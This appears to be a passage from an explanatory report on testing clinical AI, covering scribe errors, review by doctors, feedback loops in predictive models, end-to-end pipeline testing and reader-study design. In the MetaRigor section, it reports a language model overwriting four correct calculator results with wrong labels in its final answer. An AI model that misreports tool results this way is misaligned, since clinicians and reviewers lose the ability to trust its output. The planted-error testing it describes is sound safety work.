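People also put things in notes that nobody said. In a study by a scribe company, also cited by Fox and colleagues, reviewers found unsupported statements in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the notes that doctors wrote about the same consultations. The scribe did worse even though the company had an interest in a good result. The census had no human notes for comparison, so it can't show whether AI scribes add unsupported statements more often than people do.

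The benefits are easier to measure. In *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story*, Hassey and Gooch (2026) criticize scribes but don't dispute the results of an NHS evaluation that covered more than 17,000 patient encounters. Doctors and other staff spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, and appointments were 8.2% shorter. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes*, NHS England says scribes could save two to three minutes per patient. At that rate, a family doctor who sees 25 patients a day would save 50 to 75 minutes. The cardiologists who saw "plant care" in their notes still reported spending about 30% less time on documentation per visit and making more eye contact.

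These are substantial gains for doctors who otherwise finish their notes in the evening. A doctor could spend one of the saved minutes checking each note more carefully and still finish earlier than before.

### Errors that patients noticed

Some AI scribe errors get past the doctor and reach the patient. Patients have complained about such errors in their records to local branches of Healthwatch, England's official patient watchdog. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) is based on a poll of 4,039 adults and 44 accounts volunteered by members of the public. Several people had noticed mistakes that their clinicians had missed. One, a health professional, found a wrong diagnosis in their own summary. Staff eventually corrected it but called it a typo.

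*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays further cases that the Guardian reported from Healthwatch. One patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. An AI scribe left out "null", and the patient was wrongly informed that they had the condition. According to Digital Trends, the error came from a summary of an MRI scan. Another scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. A third left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.

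We can't estimate how common such errors are from these accounts, because people with a complaint are more likely to write in. One person said that a letter was more accurate than earlier ones, and Healthwatch England say it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians. But the cases show that a signed note can contain a serious mistake. The reports of errors also come only from patients who read their records and understood enough to object. Somebody who had never heard of demyelination, or who already took several medicines, could easily have missed the mistake.

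### Does the doctor's review catch the errors?

Vendors and health services often answer such concerns by saying that a clinician checks every note, and there is some evidence that this helps. *For the record*, a review of research on scribes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If review removed the same share of the errors in the census, about 4% of notes would still contain an important error after signing.

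Real scribe notes could well be worse than that. Speech recognition often produces nonsense words, which stand out, whereas a scribe error such as "Thumb spica applied" reads like a normal sentence. According to the same review, omissions are especially hard to spot because the doctor has to remember something that isn't on the screen.

Doctors do change the drafts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined drafts from 200 consultations and found that edits most often concerned tests and procedures, followed by symptoms, medicines and diagnoses. Changes of style were much rarer. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* cites an earlier analysis in which doctors edited most notes before signing them. But a count of corrections doesn't show how many errors remain, since a doctor may correct a wrong dose and overlook an invented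 allergy in the same note.

Doctors also seem to vary in how carefully they check. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK family doctors that included 141 scribe users, 44% said they find errors in 10% to 30% of their documentation. About 41% said they correct nearly all of it, and 16% said they correct a tenth or less. The last group may have better scribes or may read less carefully. A survey can't show which, because doctors can't report errors they didn't notice.

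Doctors do find omissions when researchers ask them to look for errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians reported an accidental omission in 18% of the rated notes, close to the 15% in the census. But doctors probably read more closely when they are filling in a form about errors than when they want to see the next patient.

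In a preprint from a scribe company, doctors found errors in 6.2% of the AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. This suggests that unaided doctors miss many errors, and Fox and colleagues treat it as a warning about human checks. But the automated reviewer may have flagged things that the doctors saw and considered harmless. As in the census, the result depends on what counts as an error.

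The most direct way to measure how many errors doctors catch in AI drafts is to plant errors and count how many they correct. Biro and colleagues did this in a 2025 simulation of doctors reviewing drafted replies to patients. Fox and colleagues didn't measure what doctors would catch, and they call a planted-error study of scribe notes the obvious next step. Counting edits would be a poor substitute. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians almost always had to edit AI-drafted replies before sending them, but a doctor can rewrite the greeting and leave a wrong instruction in place.

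Even a reviewer who notices an error may fail to remove it. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, describes a healthy London man in his twenties who had gone to hospital with tonsillitis. An AI tool that summarises documents for his family doctor's practice instead recorded type 2 diabetes and probable heart disease. It also gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City". An NHS representative said a staff member had spotted the mistake and begun to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version.

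The man then received an invitation to diabetic eye screening. The error came to light because he happened to have a blood test the next day, and the nurse asked about his diabetes. The NHS representative called it a one-off human error. That is true of the last step, saving the wrong version, but this would have done no harm if the summary had not been false.

Ontario did not require doctors to confirm in the software that they had checked a note, and the Auditor General recommended adding this step. It would remind doctors that they are responsible for the note, but it would not prove that they had checked it. A stricter option would be to require doctors to confirm the allergies, medicines and diagnosis separately, since the census found many of its important errors there.

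Software can help with some of this checking. In a companion study by Fox and colleagues, language models were fairly good at recognising notes with added or altered facts, scoring 0.79 to 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. For notes with missing facts, they scored only 0.50 to 0.63. Making a model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note worked better, but two versions of this method caught only 25% and 37% of the notes with an omission. Doctors also find omissions difficult to catch, so a software check may help least with the errors they most need help finding.

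### Errors that repeat in copied notes

Doctors often start a new note by copying parts of an old one, and did so long before AI scribes. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study of hospital records in which 54% to 78% of the text in notes duplicated earlier notes. Copying saves time when the old text is correct, but it also repeats any errors in a newly dated and signed note.

Suppose an AI scribe wrongly records a penicillin allergy, and four later notes copy it without anyone asking the patient again. The copies add no evidence, but a doctor or an AI summarizer could easily treat five matching notes as strong confirmation. If the patient then has the first note corrected, four wrong ones remain, and the next summary may list the allergy again.

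Under the feedback formula given earlier, if each note had a 70% chance of passing a false statement on to the next, the statement would appear in about 3.3 notes on average. But the chance probably varies a lot, because an allergy stays relevant for life and often moves from note to note, while a sore throat soon drops out.

AI tools can also make copying harder to notice. When a person copies a paragraph, the identical wording gives a careful reader a clue. A language model can word the same fact differently each time, so five copies may look like five independent observations. If an AI scribe uses the old record to draft the next note, the note will agree with the record, and the doctor will have less reason to question it.

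Each new reader could find the error, as the nurse's question about diabetes shows, but they need some reason to doubt the record. It would help if each statement in a summary linked to the note where it first appeared and named the person who observed it. A reader could then see that all five mentions of the allergy came from a single consultation.

If a company trains its next AI scribe on notes that doctors have signed, the training will treat any error the doctors missed as correct and could penalize the new model for writing an accurate note.

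### Predictions that change the data used to judge them

Records can mislead a model even when every entry is true. If a prediction changes a patient's treatment, it may also change the outcome that the hospital later uses to judge the prediction.

Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of test results develop sepsis without early treatment. A model trained on old records correctly gives these patients a 40% risk. The hospital turns on an alert based on the model, doctors treat the patients early, and only 10 of the 100 develop sepsis. In the new records, the alert's positive predictive value has fallen from 40% to 10%, although it has prevented 30 cases.

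Retraining the model on the new records would make things worse, because it would learn that this pattern carries a 10% risk. If the alert threshold is 20%, these patients would no longer trigger an alert. Doctors would stop treating them early, and the sepsis rate would return to 40 in 100. Vaid and colleagues explored this kind of feedback in a 2023 simulation.

Giving the model data on which patients received treatment may not solve the problem. If doctors treat every patient who has an alert, the new records contain no similar untreated patients, so the model can't learn what would have happened without treatment. If doctors treat only some, they probably choose the sickest, and treatment may then appear to cause sepsis.

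A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose that 50 of every 100 patients with a severe illness would survive with intensive care and only 10 without it. A model is trained on old records from a time when beds were scarce and none of these patients received intensive care, so it predicts a 10% chance of survival. Doctors see this figure and give the beds to other patients. Ten of the 100 then survive, as predicted, and 40 die who would have survived with intensive care. Van Amsterdam and colleagues described such self-fulfilling predictions in 2025.

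The second model is perfectly calibrated for these patients, while the useful sepsis alert seems to be getting worse. A hospital that looked only at accuracy on its new records might switch off the alert and keep the model that leads to deaths. To tell the useful model from the harmful one, the hospital would have to compare outcomes for similar patients whose doctors did and did not see the prediction.

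## How to test the whole chain before and during use

A hospital can find many faults in an AI pipeline before any patient depends on it. Some checks need only a meeting and a diagram, while others need months of live data. It makes sense to start with the simpler ones, because there is little point in paying doctors to review a thousand results if the software was comparing every score with the wrong threshold.

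### Mapping the chain and ranking its hazards

The team first lists every component, what it receives, what it passes on and who is responsible for it. For the chest X-ray tool described earlier, the list would run from the X-ray machine to the person who reads the film. It should also include the event that starts the model because, as Corbin and colleagues point out, that event determines which patients get a prediction. If a model runs only when a doctor orders a certain blood test, it never runs for patients whose doctors didn't think of ordering the test.

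*AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), recommends that every tool have two named owners in the hospital, one who knows the clinical work and one who knows the technology. A hospital needs its own technology owner even for a tool it buys. The paper also suggests keeping the people who review a tool's safety separate from the team introducing it, where possible.

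The team then asks how each component could fail. Engineers often use a method called failure mode and effects analysis for this. For each possible failure, they score how severe the effect would be, how likely the failure is and how hard it would be to notice, usually from 1 to 10. They multiply the three scores and deal with the highest products first. For the X-ray tool, the result might look like this (the scores are invented):

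| Component and owner | Possible failure | Severity | Likelihood | Hard to notice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worklist connection (hospital IT) | Lost results appear as zeros | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
| Model (vendor) | Misses a small nodule | 8 | 5 | 5 | 200 |
| Image transfer (hospital IT) | Result goes to the wrong patient | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |
| Threshold (radiology) | Too many false flags | 4 | 5 | 2 | 40 |

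The lost results rank first, even though the model misses nodules more often, because nobody would notice the zeros. Joyce and colleagues recommend ranking risks by severity and likelihood only. That would put the missed nodule (40) well ahead of the lost results (24), so a third score for how hard a failure is to notice seems worth adding.

The product is still only a rough guide. A failure that kills patients but is rare and obvious might score 10, 2 and 2, which gives 40, the same as the false flags. A team should therefore test every potentially fatal failure, whatever its product. The list contains only failures that somebody thought of, so it helps to invite the people who will use the tool. A nurse in one of the Thai eye clinics could have warned Google's engineers that she couldn't darken the room.

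### Checking the joins

A join is a point where one component passes data to the next. Testing a join rarely requires medical judgement. The tester sends a made-up patient record through and checks that it arrives on time, in the right format, with the right units and under the right name. The tester should also try to break the join by disconnecting the server, sending the same result twice and entering a score exactly equal to the threshold.

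These faults are common even when the instructions are clear. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents (programs that write and run code with little supervision) to build a seven-stage system for analysing videos of fruit flies. In six attempts at the whole system, nearly half of the files for two stages broke the required format, and the researchers couldn't evaluate them. The agents had the same format instructions when they built one stage at a time, and they didn't make such mistakes then.

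A model can also receive a correct result and then report a wrong one. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses language models to carry out systematic reviews. In a test version with some of its instructions removed, the language model used a calculator eight times. The calculator returned the right label every time, but the model replaced four of them with wrong ones in its final answer. A test that checked only whether the labels reached the model would have missed all four errors.

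### Replaying real cases

The next test runs stored cases through the whole chain and saves every intermediate result. The cases should be consecutive, including any with blurred images or incomplete records, because a hand-picked set will probably leave out the inputs that cause problems.

Xie and colleagues first tested each stage of their program, MetaRigor, on fixed inputs, so that mistakes from earlier stages couldn't affect it. They then ran MetaRigor and three other systems on seven published reviews, from extracting numbers from studies to writing a report, with each system working from its own earlier outputs. MetaRigor correctly reported 1,539 of 2,133 facts (72%), and the next best system correctly reported 1,310 (61%).

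The saved outputs showed how some errors had spread. One review needed the number of stroke patients who had died within 90 days, with and without a procedure to remove the clot. OpenHands, a general-purpose agent, instead took the number who had died in hospital, and this mistake reached the final report.

| Deaths | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Within 90 days (correct) | 68 of 177 (38%) | 71 of 171 (42%) |
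| In hospital (used by OpenHands) | 42 of 178 (24%) | 44 of 174 (25%) |

Both sets of numbers come from the same trial, so checking that the reported numbers appear in the source would not have caught the error. Checking the estimated benefit might not have caught it either, because the death rate is about 7% lower with the procedure in both rows. But the wrong row makes the patients' chances of survival look much better than they were.

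Xie and colleagues left the literature search out of the seven-review test because systems that chose different studies would have had no common answer key. This is a reasonable compromise, but it excludes the stage where dropping a single important trial can reverse a review's conclusion. The two tests also used different cases and measures, so subtracting one set of scores from the other wouldn't show how much accuracy the systems lost by working from their own outputs. A hospital could measure this loss by running the same cases both ways and scoring them identically.

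### Corrupting an input on purpose

A replay shows only the errors that happened to occur. To find out what a particular error would do, testers can take a case that the pipeline handles correctly, change one thing at one stage and compare the final results. Suppose they enter the weights of 100 patients in pounds where the software expects kilograms. If the recommended dose changes for 60 patients and the pharmacist stops 45 of those doses, 15 of the 100 errors would reach a patient. Repeating the test with smaller and larger errors shows which sizes of error people and later components miss.

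*Toward Vibe Medicine* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of VIBEMed, a clinical system in which one language-model agent makes a diagnosis and another plans the treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 complicated cases, each with a planted early error that could lead to unsafe treatment. Another language model scored the answers on eight criteria, for a maximum of 40 points. The two agents together averaged 39.2, compared with 37.0 for the diagnostic agent alone, 31.5 for the treatment agent alone and 35.1 for an ordinary language model.

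Zhang and colleagues conclude that the combined system can detect early errors and reduce their spread, but the evidence is weak. The study used only 30 cases, all simulated, and language models both wrote the cases and scored the answers. The total score mixes error detection with qualities such as completeness and clear reasoning, so a thorough treatment plan could score well even if it repeated the planted error. The study also had no error-free versions of the cases, so we can't tell how much the errors changed the treatment. A count of how many of the 30 errors reached the treatment plan would have been more useful than the average score.

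### Finding the weak stage with gold inputs

When the final result is poor, testers can instead substitute gold inputs, as in the dashboard study, and measure how much the result improves.

Horstmann and colleagues did this with the fruit-fly system. The flies came from ten genetic lines, and scientists had used light to alter the activity of certain nerve cells. The software had to determine whether this changed how long the flies kept each foot on the ground. Its early stages track the flies and locate their body parts, later ones divide the leg movements into steps, and the last compares each line with a control group. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex, each built the whole system three times. The table gives the average score for the last stage, with a score of 1 being a pass.

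| Input to the last stage | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own results | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Correct tracking of the flies, then the agent's own results | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Correct results from all earlier stages | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Correct results, with the last stage built as a separate task | 1.00 | 0.73 |

Correcting all the stages before the last raised the two agents' final scores by 0.47 and 0.53, so most of the loss came from bad inputs to the last stage. Correcting only the fly tracking raised the scores by 0.07 and 0.03, which could easily be due to chance, even though neither agent ever passed that stage.

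The tracking errors may still have mattered. Suppose two stages fail on the same 50 of 100 cases, and a case succeeds only if both stages are right. Correcting either stage alone rescues no cases, but correcting both rescues all 50. Testers should therefore correct each stage alone, and also correct the first stage, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. Horstmann and colleagues substituted correct results at only two points, so their test can't show which of the middle stages did the most damage. The stage that locates body parts is a plausible candidate, since it passed in only one of the six complete systems and the final measurement depends on the position of the feet.

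Even with correct inputs, Claude Code scored slightly lower than when it built the last stage separately. Horstmann and colleagues take this as a sign that its code for the last stage was also weaker in the longer task, but the evidence is weak because the whole shortfall comes from one of three attempts. They attribute Codex's loss to the earlier stages alone.

The gold inputs also need checking. While preparing their tests, Horstmann and colleagues found bugs in the scientists' reference code that peer review had missed.

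A hospital can use the same method before it pays for a better model. It could give radiologists perfect flags on a set of stored X-rays and see whether their reports improve. If they don't, a more accurate model probably won't improve them either.

### Silent running

Silent running can show whether live data arrive on time and whether the tool is programmed correctly into the hospital's record system, which tests on stored cases can't. A pilot in Stanford's emergency department gives examples of the faults it can find.

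Patients who may be having a heart attack should get an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, within ten minutes of arrival. Bunney, Miller and colleagues, in *In Vitro to In Vivo Translation of AI for Clinical Use*, describe a model that estimates which patients are at risk. They programmed it into the record system, ran it silently for a short period, compared its decisions with those of the original model, corrected the faults and repeated the process. They found that:

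- the tool included ineligible patients, such as children
- the threshold had lost its fourth decimal place
- somebody had entered "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to"
- the monitoring report listed only the patients whom the tool had selected
- in 21 visits, the tool's decision didn't match its own risk score.

No test of the original model would have revealed any of these problems. Even a small change to a threshold can matter, because thresholds for rare conditions can be very low. If 0.0058 became 0.005, for example, the tool would also select every patient with a score between the two. The incomplete report could have done more harm in the long run, because a team that sees only the selected patients can't find out which patients the tool missed.

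The tool's decisions agreed with the original model's for 96% of patients. Bunney and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to missing data and differences in the calculation. Few emergency patients have acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks. In a study of older records, members of the same group counted 1,397 cases in 279,132 visits, or 0.5% (Bunney, Bloos and colleagues, 2023, *Maximizing Equity in Acute Coronary Syndrome Screening across Sociodemographic Characteristics of Patients*). The 4% of patients on whom the two versions disagree could therefore in principle include every patient with the condition. Testers should look at each disagreement and calculate agreement separately for patients who turned out to have had the condition.

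DEPLOYR, the Stanford system that ran twelve laboratory-test models silently, stores each prediction with its inputs and the time. It later adds the actual test result, so testers can trace a wrong prediction back to the data behind it. According to Corbin and colleagues, silent running can also expose a badly chosen test group. For example, developers might test a model only on patients who stayed in hospital for at least two days, but a live system can't apply that rule because nobody knows at admission how long a patient will stay. Corbin and colleagues recommend basing the final decision to launch a model on its silent results rather than its results with stored records.

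Another advantage of silent running is that nobody acts on the predictions, so they can't change the outcomes testers use to judge them, as a useful sepsis alert can after launch.

For the same reason, silent running can't show how people would respond to the output. In the study of older records, existing practice combined with the model would have identified 92.9% of patients with acute coronary syndrome. But no nurse saw the model's output, so that figure presumably assumes staff would follow every recommendation. In real use, they might ignore some, and they might become less careful with patients the tool hadn't selected. A hospital needs experiments with users to find out.

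*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) reviewed guidance published between 2019 and 2024 and found that many authors recommend silent running before launch. The review shows that experts agree on silent running, but it doesn't show that the practice has prevented harm. The Stanford faults are still a good reason to do it.

### What a test without failures proves

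Suppose a team reviews 300 cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of such a result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

A tool that fails one patient in 100 has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through a test of 300 patients without a failure. Passing such a test with no failures therefore rules out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not a lower one. A hospital that takes 50,000 X-rays a year could still have up to about 500 failures.

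Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this limit. With 3,000 cases and no failures, the limit is about 0.1%. With 30 cases, it is about 10%, so even if VIBEMed had caught every planted error, it might still miss one in ten.

The cases are often less independent than they seem. If the 300 cases come from ten days, and the fault is a failed connection that affects a whole day, the team has only ten independent observations. The true share of bad days could then be as high as 26%. Small groups of patients pose a similar problem. If only 15 of the 300 X-rays came from an old machine, the failure rate on that machine could be as high as 18%.

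The reviewers also have to recognise a failure when they see one. If they notice only half of all failures and find none in 300 cases, the true failure rate could still be about 2%.

If one of the 300 cases fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%. The team can't repair the fault and then count the other 299 cases as a perfect result, because it designed the repair after seeing them. The team needs new cases to estimate how often the repaired tool fails.

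Testers can find faults with fewer cases by choosing difficult ones from the top of the hazard list. But the failure rate on those cases won't be the rate in ordinary use, so a hospital needs both difficult cases and a random sample.

### Releasing in steps and testing again

After silent running, a hospital can turn the tool on in one ward before the others. At 50 cases a day, a failure that affects one case in 100 has a 97% chance of occurring in that ward within a week, but one that affects one case in 1,000 has only about a 30% chance. The team should decide in advance what would make it stop the rollout. Joyce and colleagues recommend a plan for switching the tool off and a substitute procedure for staff to use when it is unavailable.

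A gradual release also lets the hospital measure whether the tool helps patients. Corbin and colleagues argue that this requires estimating the tool's causal effect, which accuracy on live data doesn't measure. DEPLOYR can choose at random which predictions doctors see, so the hospital can compare patients whose predictions were shown with those whose predictions were hidden. The hospital can also compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. If the threshold is 50, patients who score 49 and 51 are probably very similar, but only those who score 51 trigger an alert. A sudden difference in their outcomes is probably due to the alert. This method measures the effect only near the threshold, and the sickest patients may benefit more or less.

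Any later change can make earlier test results out of date. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to consider a new review whenever the tool or the plan for managing its risks changes, and to name a new owner when the old one leaves. But the change may happen elsewhere in the chain, as with the software upgrade to mammography equipment that roughly tripled an AI's recall rate. Whoever maintains the X-ray machines therefore needs to know which AI tools use the images and whom to warn.

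Repeating every test after every change would be too expensive. The team can keep a fixed set of cases, rerun it automatically after each change and compare the results case by case. If only the threshold changes, rerunning these cases and recounting the alerts may be enough. If a scanner upgrade changes the images, the hospital also needs new cases and probably another short period of silent running. A new version of the model justifies repeating almost every test. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so testers should run each case several times before attributing a difference to the update.

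Each fault that staff discover in use should become a new test case. Otherwise, a later update could bring it back.

### Cost and divided responsibility

The main thing this testing requires is people's time. If two doctors each spend ten minutes on every case, reviewing 300 cases takes 100 hours. Lowering the limit on the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% takes 3,000 cases and 1,000 hours. Automatic checks of the joins need much less staff time and would catch faults like the misplaced symbol at Stanford.

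Small hospitals often can't afford the full procedure. Hussein and colleagues sort hospitals into five levels of readiness for AI. Hospitals at the lowest level rely mainly on vendors' claims. They can properly check a tool themselves only from the third level up, which requires a data science team. Hussein and colleagues also note that most US hospitals use predictive models, but only about two-thirds check their accuracy and half check them for bias.

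Hospitals can save money by testing in proportion to the risk. Joyce and colleagues describe how a central group at Bryan Health, a US hospital system, first decides which tools need the full review. Five groups of specialists then each use a 12-question assessment to review those tools. Several hospitals could also share test cases and results for the same product. Each would still have to test the connections between the product and its own systems, since another hospital's results can't show whether the local worklist displays a lost result as a zero.

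That false zero also shows the problem with divided ownership. The vendor's server might correctly report an error while the hospital's software correctly follows its rule of replacing missing values with zeros. Each side could test its own part, find nothing wrong and blame the other.

Joyce and colleagues say that often no one is clearly accountable for an individual tool. They recommend that hospitals require vendors to highlight version changes that may affect patient safety, and that hospitals and vendors agree on how to report and investigate problems. At Duke, staff can mark a safety report as involving AI, and the tool's owners then join the investigation. This matters because patients, who are often the first to notice other kinds of medical error, usually don't know that an AI was involved.

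The hospital is usually the only party that can observe the whole chain, so it makes sense for the hospital to run the end-to-end tests. It needs the vendor's help, so the contract should let it submit test cases, see the model's scores as well as the final message, and compare a new version with the old one before switching. Without the scores, the hospital may see that the final message is wrong but be unable to tell whether the model or its own software caused the error. The contract should also name who tests each connection between components and who can turn the tool off at night.

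## How to design user studies as safety tests

User studies let a hospital find out, before launch, what people do with a tool's output when some of it is wrong.

### Why an accurate model can still be unsafe

A diagnostic tool affects patients mainly through people's decisions, which depend partly on how the screen displays the output. A test without users therefore can't establish that the tool is safe, however accurate the model is. Changing the screen can also change the risk, even if the model stays the same.

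Suppose the chest X-ray model is wrong on 20 of 1,000 films. With one display, readers reject 12 of the 20 wrong results, and 8 wrong decisions remain. A new display makes every result look more certain, so readers reject only 6, and 14 wrong decisions remain. The model is 98% accurate in both cases.

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, a randomised trial, compared two ways of telling clinicians that a statistical model had identified a patient as being at high risk of a suicide attempt. One was a pop-up, and the other was a display that didn't interrupt them. Across 596 clinical encounters, the pop-up led to significantly more face-to-face risk assessments, although both messages came from the same model.

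Exam questions are a particularly poor substitute for a test with users. Bean and colleagues gave their chatbots 236 medical exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions on a condition correctly, but fewer than 20% of the people who used it answered the matching scenario correctly.

Model accuracy still matters because it determines how many wrong outputs people have to catch. But accuracy tests alone aren't enough for choosing between two models, because the share of wrong outputs people catch varies. In the experiments described earlier, the share of correct decisions when the AI was wrong ranged from about 20% for inexperienced radiologists to 60% for pathologists. A hospital can't assume that either figure applies to its own staff and screens.

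### Usability tests, reader studies and trials in practice

A usability test checks whether people can operate the tool and understand what it displays. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) calls a task critical if doing it wrongly, or not at all, could cause serious harm. For the X-ray tool, one critical task is noticing that the AI hasn't analysed a film. Testers could give each participant a worklist with three results missing, ask which film they would read next, and watch without helping. The testers record every use error, meaning a mistake in operating the tool or understanding its display. Afterwards, they ask what the participant thought the screen meant, since a slip of the mouse and a misunderstanding need different fixes.

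A small group is enough to find common problems. If a confusing symbol misleads one user in five, a test with 15 people has a 96% chance of catching it. If it misleads one in 50, the chance is only 26%. Usability tests this small can therefore find common faults in a screen, but they give poor estimates of how often those faults occur.

Testers can also compare two screens. *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support* (Blecker, Pandya and colleagues, 2019) compared two versions of an alert that recommended a drug for hospital patients with heart failure. One version interrupted clinicians as they entered orders, and the other appeared in a sidebar. The researchers assigned clinicians to a version at random so that the two groups would be broadly similar.

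Reader studies, which measure how an AI's output changes diagnoses, need several readers because people respond to the same output differently. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* included ten trainee radiologists, who changed between 4.9% and 13.9% of their ratings after seeing the AI's output. One trainee made 14 ratings more suspicious and 2 less suspicious, while another made 7 more suspicious and 23 less. A study of either trainee alone would have been misleading about the direction in which the output shifted ratings. Reader studies also need many cases, because a single unusual film can mislead every reader.

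Researchers can plant dangerous errors in a reader study because no patient depends on the answers. However, a reader study can't show how people behave on a busy ward or whether patient outcomes improve.

A hospital can also compare two displays in a trial with real patients, as in the suicide-risk trial. The software randomly assigns each clinician or patient to one of the displays, and the hospital compares what happens next. The hospital can't deliberately mislead doctors about real patients, so it has to wait for the tool's own mistakes. If the tool is wrong on 2% of films, a trial of 5,000 films will include only about 100 wrong results, split between the two displays.

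The choice of outcome matters too. The suicide-risk trial counted assessments, and its conclusion calls for larger trials to find out whether pop-ups reduce suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Pop-ups also take up the time and attention of clinicians, who may start to ignore them. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, an interview study, administrators considered an alert successful if it functioned as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to safety events, so an alert could meet their criteria even if every doctor dismissed it. The people who received the alerts wanted them to change treatment and improve patients' outcomes.

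It makes sense to do usability tests before reader studies, and reader studies before trials in practice. If a team discovers a confusing symbol halfway through a reader study, it has to either finish the study with that symbol on the screen or start again.

### Where DECIDE-AI fits

DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, is a guideline for reporting the first small studies of an AI tool in live clinical use, which come after tests on stored cases and before large randomised trials. A group of 151 experts from 18 countries helped choose its 27 items, 17 of which are specific to AI. Researchers using the checklist, which is reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, should describe the intended users and how the tool will fit into patients' care. The suggested contents of the study summary include the main safety outcomes and the human factors examined.

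DECIDE-AI covers early live studies. For the large trials that may follow, SPIRIT-AI covers the trial plan and CONSORT-AI covers the final report. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a review of AI in cancer treatment, argues that researchers shouldn't wait until they have established a model's accuracy to record how clinicians review, override or act on its recommendations. Early live studies are a good place to start recording this.

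Researchers could report all 27 DECIDE-AI items faithfully and still have a weak study, for example if they watched only three enthusiastic doctors use the tool for a week. DECIDE-AI also leaves out users' trust in the AI because there is no accepted way to measure it, according to the trade article *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released*. That omission seems reasonable for a safety test, because whether people reject a wrong result matters more than how much they say they trust the tool.

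### A study of the chest X-ray tool

Suppose a hospital group wants to know whether adding a calibrated probability to the X-ray tool's flag helps readers reject the tool's mistakes. It could test this with a study in which readers decide, for each film, whether the patient needs an urgent CT scan.

The researchers recruit 60 radiologists and specially trained radiographers from at least ten hospitals, none of whom helped develop the tool. They randomly divide the participants into three groups of 20, each with the same mix of experience. Each participant reads 100 films twice, at least four weeks apart.

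| Group | One reading | Other reading |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Without AI | Flag and a box around the finding |
| Flag and probability | Without AI | The same, plus the calibrated probability |
| Control | Without AI | Without AI |

In the first two groups, half the readers start with the AI and half without it. The control group shows how often people change their minds just because they read a film again.

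In LungIMPACT, only 0.6% of X-rays were followed by a lung cancer diagnosis, so a set of 100 ordinary X-rays would usually contain one cancer or none. The study therefore uses 25 X-rays from patients whose cancer was confirmed by later tests and 75 from patients who remained free of it. Some of the 75 show old scars or other features that resemble cancer, and blurred X-rays are as common in the full set as in the hospitals' archives.

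The AI's result is wrong on ten of each reader's films, with five unflagged cancers and five false flags. The researchers draw these errors from a pool of 40, so different readers see different ones. The best source is the tool's own mistakes during silent running, because invented mistakes may be too easy to spot and real ones come with real scores. If the researchers invented a probability of 55% for every planted error while most correct flags showed 90%, readers could use the probability to spot the errors, and it would look far more useful than it is.

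Each reader first practises on 20 other films and is told what hospital staff would be told about the tool's accuracy. The test films then appear in a different random order for each reader, with no planted errors among the first ten. Readers see the AI's result from the start, as the people who wrote reports in LungIMPACT did. Asking readers to commit to an answer before seeing the result would test a different and possibly safer way of working.

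Readers get 75 minutes for each session of 50 films, or 90 seconds per film. The researchers should adjust this time limit to the hospitals' usual pace. One phone call interrupts each session. If readers run out of time, the researchers count the unread films separately.

| Outcome | Definition |
|---|---|
| Harmful switch | Right without the AI, wrong with it |
| Helpful switch | Wrong without the AI, right with it |
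| Missed override | The reader accepts a wrong AI result |
| Time | Seconds from opening the film to the decision |
| Confidence | The reader's own estimate, from 50% to 100%, that the decision is right |

Missed overrides include every wrong decision readers make when shown a planted AI error, while harmful switches include only those where the reader was right without the AI. Suppose the readers in one group make 200 decisions on films with planted errors. They are wrong in 50 without the AI and in 100 with it. All 100 wrong decisions with the AI are missed overrides. In 40 of these, the reader was also wrong without the AI, so the other 60 are harmful switches. If the control group changed from right to wrong in 15 of 200 readings of the same films, the AI probably caused about 45 of the 60.

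Researchers should report missed cancers and unnecessary scans separately. They should also count how often readers reject correct results. Otherwise, a display that makes them distrust every result would look like a success.

Readers' confidence ratings show whether they can tell which of their decisions need a second opinion. If they are 90% sure both when they decide correctly and when they fail to override an AI error, sending doubtful films to a colleague won't catch those errors.

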